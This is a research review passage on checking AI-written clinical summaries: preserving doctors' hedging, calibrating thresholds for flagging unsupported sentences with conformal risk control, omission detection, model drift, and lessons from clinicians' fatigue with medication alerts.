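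Each model was run with two prompts. The baseline prompt only described the task. The guarded prompt added instructions to use only information in the source, add no diagnoses or interpretations, stay close to the original level of detail, and not turn hedged statements into definite ones. The table gives the range across the three models.

| Task and prompt | Findings retained | Same level, among retained | Stated as definite, among retained |
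|---|---|---|---|
| Handoff summary, baseline | 50–55% | 43–46% | 38–42% |
| Handoff summary, guarded | 59–68% | 56–63% | 24–29% |
| Patient version, baseline | 33–48% | 34–39% | 43–45% |
| Patient version, guarded | 37–51% | 43–48% | 34–40% |

Across both tasks, models given the baseline prompt preserved the original level of certainty in only 33.64% to 45.55% of retained findings. The guarded prompt raised this by 7 to 19 percentage points, with larger gains in the handoff summaries. Du and colleagues added all the instructions at once, so it is unclear how much the one about hedges contributed. Even in the best case, the models stated about a quarter of the retained findings as definite.

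These figures probably overstate how often a doctor's doubt disappears. The results for the two tasks pool all five levels, including the "certain absent" pairs (about 35% of the total), where there was no doubt to lose. The scoring of the outputs may also have depended on the same list of phrases. In that case, a patient version with "you do not have pneumonia" would count as saying that pneumonia is definitely present, because the list has "no" and "denies" but not "not". This would exaggerate the shift towards certainty, and could make the guarded prompt look better than it is, because that prompt encourages models to stay close to the source's wording. Two reviewers with medical backgrounds checked 891 of the pairs and judged 82% correct on average, so some of the apparent changes are labelling errors.

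The benchmark has no level for diagnoses that the record states outright, so it cannot measure false doubt, where the record has "pulmonary embolism" but the summary has "possible pulmonary embolism".

Edits to real notes also suggest that AI drafts can sound too certain, though the evidence is modest. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, compared 62,811 sections of AI scribe drafts with the final notes at University of California Health. In the sentences they reworded, clinicians introduced hedging in 4,803 sections and removed it completely from 3,135. The most common change was from "likely" to "possibly". About 90% of sections had no such edit, and many of the others became more certain. The drafts may also have matched the conversation, since doctors do not tell patients every doubt.

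### Could a checker compare levels of certainty?

Models recognize hedges better than they preserve them. When Du and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 500 short extracts and asked how certain each finding was, it chose the correct level out of five 78.4% of the time. It did best on "certain absent" (F1 of 95 out of 100) and worst on "possible" (67). A system could therefore ask a second model to rate the certainty of a diagnosis in both the record and the summary, and flag the statement if the ratings differ.

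Judging the two passages together may work better than rating each separately. When Gemini judged two to five extracts at once, its F1 rose from 72 to 83 for "probable" and from 67 to 76 for "possible". Measures of overall text similarity would be little use here. BERTScore, a common one, was between 82 and 86 out of 100 for every model, task and prompt, although the share of findings at the right level ranged from 34% to 63%.

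### What hedging words mean to clinicians

The word used to express doubt can change a patient's treatment. In an example from MIT News, a doctor might order a CT scan to confirm pneumonia described as "possible" but start antibiotics immediately if it is described as "likely". But doctors do not agree on how much doubt each word expresses.

Da Silva, Mendes and colleagues (2022), in *Communication in radiology*, asked 56 radiologists and 50 referring physicians at a Brazilian cancer centre to rank ten terms from 1 (most against a diagnosis) to 10 (most in favour). Agreement was poor, with kappa values of 0.10 to 0.35. Radiologists placed "possible" anywhere from 2 to 9. On average, they ranked it below "probably" (6.9 against 7.8), but the referring physicians ranked the two almost equally (7.8 against 8.0). A summary that copies a radiologist's "possible" exactly can therefore still mislead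 the referring physician about how likely the radiologist thought the diagnosis was.

Averages hide much of this disagreement. A systematic review by Hashim selected terms that people interpreted fairly consistently, and found that "possible" meant about a 40% chance and "likely" or "probable" about 70%. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* reviewed 24 studies that asked people to put numbers on such words, and found wide variation both between and within studies.

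Doctors agree more when they only have to say which of two phrases is stronger. Rabaey and colleagues had four language models compare 42 common hedging phrases in pairs, using sentences from real reports, and ranked the phrases from the results. Six doctors then judged 50 of the pairs. Each agreed with the ranking on 66–86% of them, and the doctors agreed substantially with one another (kappa of 0.72). Agreement was much higher than in da Silva and colleagues' survey, perhaps because picking the stronger of two phrases is easier than placing ten terms on a scale.

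A sensible system would flag only large changes in meaning, such as when a summary drops a hedge or gives a diagnosis as possible after a scan ruled it out. If a summary replaces "suspected" with "possible", clinicians may not agree on whether the meaning has changed. Even Du and colleagues' paper puts "suspicious for" under "probable" in one list and under "possible" in another.

Doctors sometimes hedge for reasons other than doubt. Radiologists also do it because they fear legal trouble or want to soften a finding, according to *Improved Diagnostic Confidence Imparted by Radiologists in Radiology Reports After Educational Interventions*. A model cannot tell the reason from the wording alone, so the safest course is still to copy the hedge.

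### Keeping the two kinds of doubt apart on screen

If a system inserted "possibly" to express its own uncertainty, the reader could not tell whether the word came from the doctor. The simplest remedy is to keep the doctors' expressions of doubt in the text and show the system's uncertainty only with visual marks. The table shows this option and three others.

| Display | Doctors' doubt | System's doubt | Weakness |
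|---|---|---|---|
| Words and marks | The record's own phrase | Coloured background | Readers may take the colour for clinical doubt |
| Two labels | "Recorded as possible", with a link to the note | "Check: the record has 'possible', the summary has 'definite'" | More to read |
| Separate field | A certainty column beside each diagnosis | Flag on the text | Suits lists of diagnoses better than prose |
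| Number | "About 40%" | Flag without a number | Looks more exact than it is |

Chen, Nagendran and colleagues (2021), in *The diagnostic certainty levels of junior clinicians*, studied electronic hospital forms that contained the working diagnosis and, in a separate field, an adjective for how certain the clinician was. The software could copy the adjective from a form like this instead of having to extract it from a sentence.

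Numbers would avoid some of the confusion over words, and *Embracing Uncertainty*, a brief from the American health agency AHRQ, recommends them for that reason. Rabaey and colleagues' method could produce them by comparing a hedged sentence with phrases in their ranking and converting its position into a probability, for about 4.5 cents per finding. But the result measures how certain the sentence sounds, not the patient's chance of having the disease. A reader might also mistake "40%" for the model's confidence in its own text. A number from the doctor would be more meaningful. In a study described in *Defining and Measuring Diagnostic Uncertainty in Medicine*, clinicians rated how sure they were about heart failure from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted ratings from 21 to 79 as uncertain.

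None of these studies tested any of the four displays with clinicians. The closest experiment tested wording on members of the public. In *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions, most of them with help from a fictional AI search engine that was right half the time. For one group, half of the AI's answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", and for another with a phrase such as "It's not clear, but". The researchers chose which answers to hedge at random, so the hedges did not indicate which answers were wrong.

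People who saw the first-person wording answered 72.8% of questions correctly, compared with 63.9% for those who saw no hedges. Those who saw the impersonal wording scored 67.9%, which was not significantly different from no hedges. The wording also seemed to affect where people thought the doubt came from. When Kim and colleagues asked why the AI expressed uncertainty, 20.7% of the first-person group blamed the AI's own limitations, compared with 7.4% of the impersonal group. But even in the first-person group, 41.3% thought that the information was conflicting or unreliable or that the question was hard.

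Clinicians may interpret such phrases differently, and a label on a summary is not the same as the opening of an answer. Still, if "I'm not sure" leaves many readers thinking the evidence is unclear, an unexplained coloured background is unlikely to be clearer. A label such as "the record has 'possible', the summary has 'definite'" at least shows the clinician what to compare.

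## How is the threshold for flagging set?

Developers often keep a detector's default threshold, usually 0.5, or pick the threshold with the best F1 on labelled examples. Neither choice limits how many errors go unflagged.

### Default and best-F1 thresholds

A developer cannot tell from a default threshold of 0.5 how many errors will score above it, because 0.5 is a point on the detector's own scale. Bedi and colleagues counted a summary as a failure if it had at least one unsupported sentence with no flag, and they wanted at most 15% of summaries to fail. At the default threshold, 15.8–19.6% of summaries failed in five of the seven combinations of detector and text that they tested. The default was too strict in another case, where an entailment classifier kept failures on radiology reports to about 6%, but only by flagging 58% of the sentences.

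The best-F1 threshold has a different problem, because F1 weights precision and recall equally. In the earlier example of a summary with 4 wrong statements, the six flags that catch 3 of them have an F1 of 0.60, while the twelve flags that catch all 4 have an F1 of 0.50. The best-F1 threshold therefore misses an error. Bedi and colleagues tested three detectors on five kinds of text, and best-F1 thresholds put the failure rate clearly above 15% in 9 of the 15 cases. In the worst case, 71% of summaries failed.

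### Starting from the failure rate

In conformal risk control, the developer chooses an acceptable failure rate, called α, and uses labelled examples to find a threshold that meets it. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues derived the method in *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) from conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and others had developed since the late 1990s. Conformal prediction produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. Conformal risk control extends this to other measures of error, but for a pass-or-fail measure like the one here, both methods give the same threshold.

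The developer collects n summaries like those the system will handle, known as the calibration set, and gets every sentence labelled as supported or unsupported. For each possible threshold λ, software flags the sentences that score λ or less and works out R(λ), the share of the n summaries that fail. The system then uses the lowest threshold that satisfies

n/(n+1) × R(λ) + 1/(n+1) ≤ α

With 99 summaries and α = 0.15, k failures make the left side k/100 + 1/100. This is at most 0.15 when k is 14 or less, so the rule allows 14 failing summaries. With these invented counts, the system would use 0.6:

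| Threshold | Summaries that fail, out of 99 | Left side of the rule | Flags per summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 22 | 0.23 | 1.9 |
| 0.5 | 17 | 0.18 | 2.4 |
| 0.6 | 14 | 0.15 | 3.1 |
| 0.7 | 9 | 0.10 | 4.0 |

The extra 1/(n+1) accounts for the next summary, which nobody has labelled and which the rule counts as a failure. Suppose someone had labels for all 100 summaries, including the next one, and chose the lowest threshold at which no more than 15 failed. If each of the 100 was equally likely to come last, the last one would fail with a probability of at most 15%. The developer doesn't have the last label and assumes that summary fails, so the developer chooses the same threshold or a higher one. A higher threshold only adds flags, so it cannot make the last summary more likely to fail.

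The correction matters most when there are few labelled summaries. With five, the left side is at least 1/6, or about 0.17, so no threshold meets a 15% limit and the system has to flag everything.

The argument holds even if the scores are inaccurate, as long as the new summaries resemble the labelled ones and the measure of failure never gets worse as the threshold rises. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that without the second condition, the failure rate can come arbitrarily close to 100%. Flag precision doesn't meet that condition, because raising the threshold may add correct flags or false alarms. The rule therefore can't guarantee that, say, half of the flags will be correct.

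### From removing claims to flagging them

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, used this kind of threshold to delete doubtful claims. GPT-4 answered 50 requests for biographies, 50 questions people had typed into Google, and 50 mathematics problems. Mohri and Hashimoto split the answers into claims and checked each claim themselves, because they had found many errors in crowd workers' labels. Their best scoring method counted how many of five further answers to the same prompt also contained the claim. The system removed claims that scored below the threshold, and GPT-4 combined the rest into a new text.

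Only about a quarter of the original biographies were free of false claims. With a target of 80%, the system reached roughly that share and kept about half of the claims. For example, it removed the date of birth and a line about award nominations from a biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy. For the Google questions, removing about a quarter of the claims raised the share of fully correct answers by around 15 percentage points.

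Bedi and colleagues use the same calculation as Mohri and Hashimoto, but flag low-scoring text instead of removing it. Mohri and Hashimoto count an answer as a failure if a false claim remains in it, while Bedi and colleagues count a summary as a failure if an unsupported sentence is left unflagged. The threshold is the same in both cases, but with flags, a true sentence that scores badly stays in the note.

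Bedi and colleagues also calibrated a system that withholds a whole summary when its sentences score badly. To meet the same 15% limit, the system had to reject 28–84% of summaries, many of which had no unsupported sentences.

### CARE on five kinds of text

Bedi and colleagues tested their system, CARE, on 123 visit transcripts and 500 documents of each of the other four kinds. They used GPT-5-mini's five-rating scores and GPT-5's labels. They set the threshold on a random 70% of the documents, measured failures on the other 30%, and repeated this 100 times. Three clinicians also tried the flags in a small study, but the figures below come only from the benchmark.

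| Summaries of | Threshold in one split | Flags per summary | Unsupported sentences caught | Flags on unsupported sentences (calculated) | Summaries that fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit transcripts | 0.7 | 3.7 | 88% | 28% | 12.2% |
| Hospital stays | 0.6 | 2.3 | 86% | 39% | 12.5% |
| Radiology reports | 0.5 | 1.2 | 83% | 22% | 5.7% |
| The hospital's own discharge records | 0.8 | 8.1 | 95% | 36% | 12.8% |
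| Biomedical articles | 0.5 | 1.0 | 86% | 49% | 6.8% |

The average failure rate stayed below 15% for every kind of text. It was far below 15% for radiology reports and biomedical articles, probably because so many sentences score exactly 0.5. A threshold just below 0.5 would leave all of those sentences unflagged and might push the failure rate past the limit.

The discharge summaries needed the highest threshold because they are long, averaging about 36 sentences, of which about three are unsupported. If flags caught each unsupported sentence 90% of the time, independently, they would catch all three in only 73% of summaries (0.9³). Reducing the share of summaries with a missed sentence to 15% takes a recall of about 95% per sentence, which is close to what the system achieved.

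Bedi and colleagues also give the full output for one visit. Louis, a 58-year-old man with heart failure, had gone to the emergency room after getting short of breath at tennis. Llama's note had 33 sentences, and the system flagged six of them at a threshold of 0.7, all from the plan at the end:

| Flagged sentence, shortened | Score | GPT-5's label |
|---|---|---|
| Add carvedilol 25 mg twice daily for blood pressure | 0.5 | Supported |
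| Keep avoiding salty foods, follow a low-sodium diet | 0.5 | Supported |
| Monitor blood pressure and report changes | 0.1 | Unsupported |
| Schedule a follow-up appointment | 0.0 | Supported |
| The nurse will review medications and explain how to take them | 0.5 | Unsupported |
| The patient will be monitored and report concerns | 0.1 | Supported |

The flags caught both unsupported sentences, at a density of 18% and a precision of one in three. If the threshold had been 0.4, the sentence about the nurse would not have been flagged and the summary would have counted as a failure. GPT-5-mini rated the sentence about the follow-up appointment unsupported all five times, but GPT-5 labelled it supported. One of them must be wrong, so the number of false flags depends on which is right.

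### The scorer decides how much clinicians read

Calibration works with any scorer, but a weak scorer has to flag many more sentences to meet the same limit. The table gives the percentage of summary sentences flagged after Bedi and colleagues calibrated each scorer to a 15% limit. They tested two of the alternative language models on only two kinds of text.

| Scorer | Visits | Hospital stays | Radiology | Discharge | Articles |
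|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 14 | 14 | 24 | 23 | 8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17 | 15 | – | – | – |
| AlignScore, a classifier for comparing texts | 66 | 59 | 35 | 77 | 20 |
| Entailment classifier | 48 | 61 | 40 | 74 | 49 |
| Text similarity (BERT) | 86 | 85 | 44 | 95 | 55 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model | 100 | 100 | – | – | – |

The three non-language-model scorers had failure rates of 9.7–15.9%, so the calibration worked roughly as intended for all of them. Qwen never failed because the system flagged every sentence, which is valid but useless to a clinician. GPT-5-mini may have an advantage because a related model, GPT-5, supplied the labels. But Gemini, which comes from another developer, needed only slightly more flags than GPT-5-mini, so GPT-5-mini's relationship to GPT-5 probably explains little of the gap.

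In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion. When they removed low-scoring claims from answers based on a supplied text, small entailment classifiers matched or beat language models as scorers while using less than a hundredth of the computation. But the scorers they tested were open models, many of them small, and most of the comparison used biographies checked against Wikipedia. Bedi and colleagues' results are partly consistent with this, since the entailment classifier beat Qwen3.5-4B by a wide margin. A hospital that has to keep its data on its own computers should therefore test several scorers on its own notes and use the one that needs the fewest flags.

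Bedi and colleagues estimate that scoring the summary sentences with commercial models cost less than 7 cents per document, even for the longest records. Looking for omissions as well brought the total for those records to 87 cents each.

### Two thresholds for omissions

A sentence in the patient's record counts as an omission only if it is important and the summary leaves it out. The judge therefore scores each sentence in the record for importance and for absence from the summary, and the system flags it when both scores reach their thresholds. Failure is the fraction of a document's true omissions that the system doesn't flag, so missing 1 of 20 counts as 0.05, not as a complete failure.

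Developers cannot set the thresholds for importance and absence separately. Bedi and colleagues calibrated the importance threshold first, then added an uncalibrated absence threshold. The absence threshold removed flags that the calibration had relied on, and the average share of missed omissions rose to 19–50%.

A procedure called Learn Then Test chooses from 441 pairs of thresholds. The pairs are put in a fixed order before the results are seen, starting with those that flag nearly everything. For each pair, a statistical test checks whether the evidence is strong enough to rule out an average miss rate above 15%. The procedure stops at the first pair that does not pass, and the system uses whichever of the earlier pairs flags the fewest sentences. This gives 95% confidence that the chosen pair meets the limit. The procedure needs at least 19 labelled documents, because a pair with a 15%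 miss rate could still get a perfect result on 18 documents more than 5% of the time (0.85¹⁸ ≈ 0.054).

For long records, the system had to flag 62–72% of the source to meet the limit, or 71 of 115 sentences for a typical hospital stay and 236 of 359 for a discharge record. These summaries are 7 to 13 times shorter than the source, so they leave out most of it, and the judge's scores do not separate the important omissions well from the rest.

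Even with that many flags, 63% of hospital stays and 94% of discharge records had at least one important omission that was not flagged. About a fifth of the flagged sentences in the discharge records repeated something already flagged, because clinicians copy text from one note to the next. Showing each repeated passage only once would save some reading.

### What a limit of 15% still allows

Bedi and colleagues chose 15% as a moderate example and do not recommend it for clinical use. For a clinician who signs 20 notes a day, a 15% limit allows an average of three notes a day with an unsupported sentence that isn't flagged. At the 12.2% rate measured for visit notes, the average would be about 2.4.

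The limit is looser than it sounds because it applies to all summaries, including those with no errors. Llama's radiology summaries averaged about 0.32 unsupported sentences each, so at most about 32 in 100 contained one. The flags missed an error in 5.7 of every 100 summaries, which is at least 18% of the summaries that had errors. If the failure rate had been the full 15%, that share would have been at least 47%.

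This problem gets worse as the summarizer improves, because the same limit can be met with fewer flags. If only 10% of summaries contained an unsupported sentence, a system could flag nothing and still meet a limit of 15%. With enough labelled examples, the rule would set the threshold to 0 and flag only the sentences that the judge rated unsupported all five times. A developer therefore has to lower α as the model improves, which requires more labelled summaries. A limit of 1% needs at least 99, and with exactly 99, none may fail.

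Every failure also counts the same, so an unflagged instruction to see the family doctor counts as much as an unflagged "no known drug allergies". Developers can give serious errors more weight within the same mathematics, but Bedi and colleagues did not because their data had no clinically validated weights for harm.

### An average over hospitals and documents

The theorem in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) shows that the guarantee averages over both the new summary and the labelled examples the developer collected. An individual hospital, however, has only one calibration set. If many hospitals each labelled 99 summaries and used α = 0.15, their true failure rates would average no more than 15%, with a standard deviation of up to about 3.6 percentage points, and about one hospital in five could end up above 18%. These figures assume that no two scores are tied.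 A hospital that wants more certainty about its own threshold could use the kind of test that Bedi and colleagues applied to omissions, which usually means accepting more flags.

The average can also hide differences between types of document. Suppose that 80% of a hospital's summaries cover short visits, and 5% of these fail, while the other 20% cover long admissions, and 55% of these fail. The overall failure rate is 15% (0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 55%), even though the flags are unreliable for the sickest patients. Setting a separate threshold for each type of document would prevent this, but each type would need its own labelled examples.

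### Labels from another model

The limit applies to errors as the labeller defines them. GPT-5 was the labeller in Bedi and colleagues' benchmark, and it was more lenient than clinicians about visit notes. In 15 notes that two clinicians also labelled, it found only about half of the sentences they considered unsupported. GPT-5-mini had given a perfect score to 7 of the 19 sentences that GPT-5 missed, so no useful threshold would have flagged those 7.

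One of the 15 visit notes failed by GPT-5's labels, but three or four (20% or 27%) failed by the clinicians' labels. These numbers are small, and only 9–11% of all 46 documents the clinicians labelled failed by their labels. Still, ambient scribes produce visit notes, so the worse result is for the most common use.

A hospital could avoid the problem by having clinicians label the calibration set. Experts in *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries* needed 12 minutes per summary. At that rate, one clinician would need about 20 hours to label 99 summaries. That is little work for a tool used on thousands of notes, though the hospital would have to repeat it whenever the threshold needed resetting.

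### When the documents or the model change

An unchanged threshold can become outdated because its guarantee holds only while new summaries resemble the calibration set. Suppose one summary in ten now comes from a new clinic whose notes look nothing like the old ones. In the worst case, all of that clinic's summaries fail, and the overall failure rate rises from 15% to 23.5% (0.9 × 15% + 10%).

Bedi and colleagues tested a milder change by calibrating on short documents and applying the threshold to long ones. The failure rate for the discharge records rose to 17.5%, from 12.7% with a random split. It stayed below 15% for the other four kinds of text. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that weighting the labelled examples restores the guarantee if only the mix of documents changes. For example, if long admissions become twice as common relative to other documents, each long one in the calibration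 set counts double. Weighting doesn't help if the model starts making different errors on the same kind of document, which can happen when a vendor replaces the model.

Chen and colleagues tested that situation by using Mohri and Hashimoto's labelled GPT-4 claims to set thresholds for text by smaller open models. The share of outputs with no false claims then sometimes fell below the target, especially for mathematics and strict targets. They also replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in the test outputs with plausible false ones written by another model, and accuracy dropped sharply. Adding enough such false claims to the calibration set brought accuracy back to the target, but the threshold became so strict that many more outputs ended up empty. The equivalent in a flagging system would be a summary with nearly every sentence flagged.

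Resetting the threshold for a new model can also change how many flags clinicians see. In Bedi and colleagues' tests, staying below 15% took many more flags when newer models wrote the summaries:

| Model that wrote the summary | Visit notes flagged | Hospital-stay summaries flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 14% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38% | 37% |
| GPT-5-mini | 48% | 41% |
| GPT-5 | 62% | 45% |

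The newer models seem to write more sentences that the judge rates as only partly supported, though many of these may be reasonable inferences rather than errors. The benchmark's headline figure of 8–24% therefore depends heavily on the choice of Llama. A hospital that uses a recent commercial model should probably expect a figure closer to those in the lower rows of the table, unless it has a better judge or more permissive instructions.

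Drift is also hard to detect from a small sample. If a hospital labels 50 summaries a month and the true failure rate is 15%, the measured rate will vary by about 5 percentage points from month to month by chance. A rise to 20% could go unnoticed for months. The hospital can track the number of flags per summary daily because this requires no labels, and a sudden change would be a good reason to label a new set. The flag count would not reveal errors that the judge scores as supported, even if they became common.

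## How many flags can clinicians take before they ignore them?

The closest evidence comes from the pop-up alerts that hospital software shows when clinicians prescribe drugs. Clinicians dismiss most of these alerts, and they may do the same with flags if few flags mark real errors. The share of flags that do depends heavily on how rare errors are.

### Why rare errors make most flags wrong

Suppose a checker flags 85% of wrong statements and 10% of correct ones. A summary of 20 statements with a 5% error rate contains, on average, one wrong statement and 19 correct ones. The checker would then produce an average of 0.85 flags on wrong statements and 1.9 on correct ones, or 2.75 in total, so 31% of its flags would mark actual errors. The table repeats the calculation for other error rates.

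| Statements that are wrong | Flags on errors | Flags on correct statements | Flags per summary | Flag precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.70 | 1.80 | 3.50 | 49% |
| 5% | 0.85 | 1.90 | 2.75 | 31% |
| 1% | 0.17 | 1.98 | 2.15 | 8% |

When the error rate falls from 5% to 1%, the clinician sees only about a fifth fewer flags, but nearly all of them are false alarms. At the 1% rate, 20 summaries a day produce 43 flags, of which three or four fall on errors.

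At a 1% error rate, a checker that caught every error would raise precision only from 8% to 9%. Getting precision back to 31% would require cutting false alarms from 10% of correct statements to about 2%. The middle row is close to what Bedi and colleagues measured in visit notes, where 4.4% of sentences were unsupported and about 28% of flags marked those sentences.

Many of the errors that flags catch are minor. Clinicians in Asgari and colleagues' study rated 44% of hallucinations as serious. If a checker is as likely to catch a serious error as a minor one, about 14% of flags in the middle row would point to a serious error, and under 4% in the bottom row.

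A careful clinician would therefore check a flag and leave the text unchanged 69% of the time at a 5% error rate and 92% of the time at 1%. A high dismissal rate doesn't by itself show that clinicians have stopped paying attention.

### How often clinicians override medication alerts

Prescribing software checks each order against the patient's allergies, other drugs and test results, and shows an alert if it finds a conflict. The clinician can change the order or override the alert. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. A newer review of drug interaction alerts, *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025), estimated a pooled override rate of 79.8%, though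 it had not been peer-reviewed when it was posted.

Many overrides are reasonable. In the studies that Poly and colleagues collected, expert reviewers judged 29% to 100% of overrides appropriate, often because the patient had already tolerated the drug or the clinician planned to monitor them. But all five studies that looked at patient harm reported more adverse drug events from inappropriate overrides.

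An override can also be a decision to look further. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* tracked an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease, which appeared 1,243 times. Clinicians overrode it 742 times, but in 650 of these cases they chose a reason such as repeating the measurement, reviewing the chart or talking to the patient. The data do not show how often clinicians then took those steps.

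It is also unclear how much patients benefit when clinicians do follow alerts. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) pooled eight studies with 43,413 patients. Interaction alerts modestly changed prescribing (odds ratio 2.08), but the small drop in harmful interactions could have been due to chance (odds ratio 0.86, 95% confidence interval 0.56 to 1.34).

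### Overload or justified disbelief?

Clinicians may ignore alerts because there are too many to consider properly, or because they have learned that most are not worth acting on. Showing fewer alerts addresses the first problem, even if some useful ones are lost, but to regain clinicians' trust, the remaining alerts have to be right more often.

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) analysed three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City. The median clinician received over 4,000 reminders a year about things like vaccinations and accepted 19% of them. For each extra reminder per visit, clinicians' acceptance rate was 30% lower. It was also 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats, meaning that the same clinician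 had already seen the reminder for the same patient that year. Clinicians with more visits or more patients were no less likely to accept reminders, so a heavy workload alone did not explain why clinicians ignored them.

Overload could explain the effect of extra reminders. Disbelief could explain the response to repeated reminders at least as well as overload does, because a reminder that the clinician has already dealt with usually adds no new information. When clinicians had overridden a reminder once, they overrode its repeats 87.9% of the time.

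With a drop of 30% per added reminder, a clinician who accepts 30% of reminders when there is one per visit would accept 21% when there are two, and so on. The average number accepted per visit would be 0.30 with one reminder, 0.42 with two, 0.44 with three, 0.41 with four and 0.36 with five. Each reminder beyond the third would therefore lower the total. But Ancker and colleagues compared different clinicians and did not vary the number of reminders for the same person, so the true effect could be weaker. The total could also peak at a different number for flags.

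Evidence is mixed on whether the number of alerts affects how often clinicians override them. Ancker and colleagues cite an influential review and a later study that found no link between the number of alerts and the share overridden. But *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes a British study in which nurses who got more than 20 alerts per shift reported less vigilance and more overrides than those who got fewer than 10. That study relied partly on nurses' self-reports.

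Clinicians may also tire of a particular alert over time. Ancker and colleagues tracked six new reminders and saw an early peak followed by a decline for only one, about flu vaccination, probably because patients seen later in the season had already been vaccinated elsewhere. But in a randomized trial they cite, the response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for research fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

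Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, found that only one of 22 systematic reviews gave a working definition of alert fatigue. They suggest looking at override rates by type of alert. If clinicians override every type about equally often, however useful it is, they have probably stopped distinguishing between them. If the rates differ, clinicians are still choosing, though they may choose badly. Two of the studies in Poly and colleagues' review show one pattern each:

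| Setting | Type of alert | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care, 2016 | Allergy | about 80% | 83% |
| | Dose | about 82% | 85% |
| | Drug interaction | about 87% | 0% |
| Outpatients, 2009–2011 | Allergy | 77% | 92% |
| | Duplicate drug | 29% | 82% |
| | Drug interaction | 60% | 12% |

In intensive care, clinicians overrode all three types of alert at nearly the same rate, even though none of their overrides of interaction alerts were appropriate. That pattern looks like fatigue. The outpatient clinicians accepted most alerts about duplicate drugs, so they were evidently reading the alerts. They seem to have misjudged interaction alerts in particular, and showing them fewer alerts might not have corrected that.

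Clinicians also have good reason to ignore some alerts. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* found that 68% of a sample of overrides were appropriate among the 62 primary care providers who overrode interaction alerts most often. In *Applying Clinical Decision Support Design Best Practices*, a randomized trial in 28 primary care clinics, an alert built mostly to the software vendor's specifications had changed no prescriptions by the interim analysis. The clinics' staff had had little time to tire of that alert, though other alerts could already have tired them. One participant in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said that "we don't rely on those alerts, so there's no fatigue involved".

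Ignoring flags can harm patients even when clinicians have good reason to distrust them. Ancker and colleagues suggest that clinicians may respond to alerts about as often as the alerts prove right, a habit known as probability matching. The checker flagged 85% of errors. If clinicians treated its flags this way at 31% precision and couldn't tell good flags from bad ones, they would check 31% of flags and find about 26% of all errors (0.85 × 0.31). At 8% precision, they would find about 7%.

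### Does removing weak alerts help?

The strongest evidence comes from a randomized trial in nine Dutch intensive care units with 9,887 patients. The units switched, in random order, to software that showed alerts only for drug combinations considered high-risk in intensive care. Patients then received 12% fewer high-risk combinations per 1,000 drug doses, after adjustment for differences between units and patients (95% confidence interval 5% to 18%). Only five of the units had interaction alerts before the trial, so part of the benefit may come from the other four getting alerts for the first time rather than from removing alerts for lower-risk combinations.

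Evidence without a control group points the same way. Ancker and colleagues cite a study in which pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after a hospital removed irrelevant alerts. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* studied software that already screened out many unimportant interactions. Clinicians accepted 40% of the remaining alerts, about twice the average rate implied by O'Sullivan and colleagues' review. They still overrode most alerts, so better selection reduces the problem but doesn't solve it.

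### Is a highlight like an alert?

An alert usually interrupts an order until the clinician clicks something. A flag highlights text that the clinician is supposed to read anyway, and they can pass over it without clicking. Flags should therefore be less irritating than alerts, but they may be easier to miss.

*A randomized trial of the effectiveness of on-demand versus computer-triggered drug decision support* (2008) compared alerts that appeared automatically with alerts that appeared only when physicians asked for a check of a patient's drugs. Each of the 28 primary care physicians was assigned to one type of alert, and all of them could set how severe a problem had to be before the software warned them.

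| | Automatic alerts | On request |
|---|---|---|
| Prescribing problems the software found | 6,505 | 4,445 |
| Problems the physician saw | 668 (10.3%) | 41 (0.9%) |
| Prescriptions revised, among problems seen | 81 (12.1%) | 31 (75.6%) |
| Prescriptions revised, among all problems (calculated) | 1.2% | 0.7% |

Physicians acted on most of the warnings they requested, but they rarely requested any. When warnings interrupted them instead, they made more corrections overall but ignored hundreds of warnings. Neither design reduced the total number of prescribing problems.

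Highlights fall between these two designs because they appear without a request but do not require a response. A less intrusive display can work. In one hospital project, staff replaced a frequent pop-up about COVID precautions with quieter prompts, and the share of symptomatic inpatients with precautions ordered rose from 23% to 61%. The project had no control group, and the team redesigned more than the pop-up.

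Clinicians have also usually thought about a drug before prescribing it, so they can often dismiss an interaction alert from memory, as physicians in the 2008 trial did when they already knew of the interaction. But they may not know whether a statement in an AI summary matches the record, so they cannot judge a flag without looking. This makes flags more useful than alerts about known risks, but each one takes longer to deal with. If checking a flag means searching the chart, skipping it saves time but is safe only when the statement is correct.

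Repetition could affect flags too. Each summary has new content, but models reuse stock sentences. In Bedi and colleagues' example visit note, the system flagged an instruction to schedule a follow-up appointment. If it flagged that sentence in most notes, the clinician could soon learn to ignore that flag, and perhaps the flags near it.

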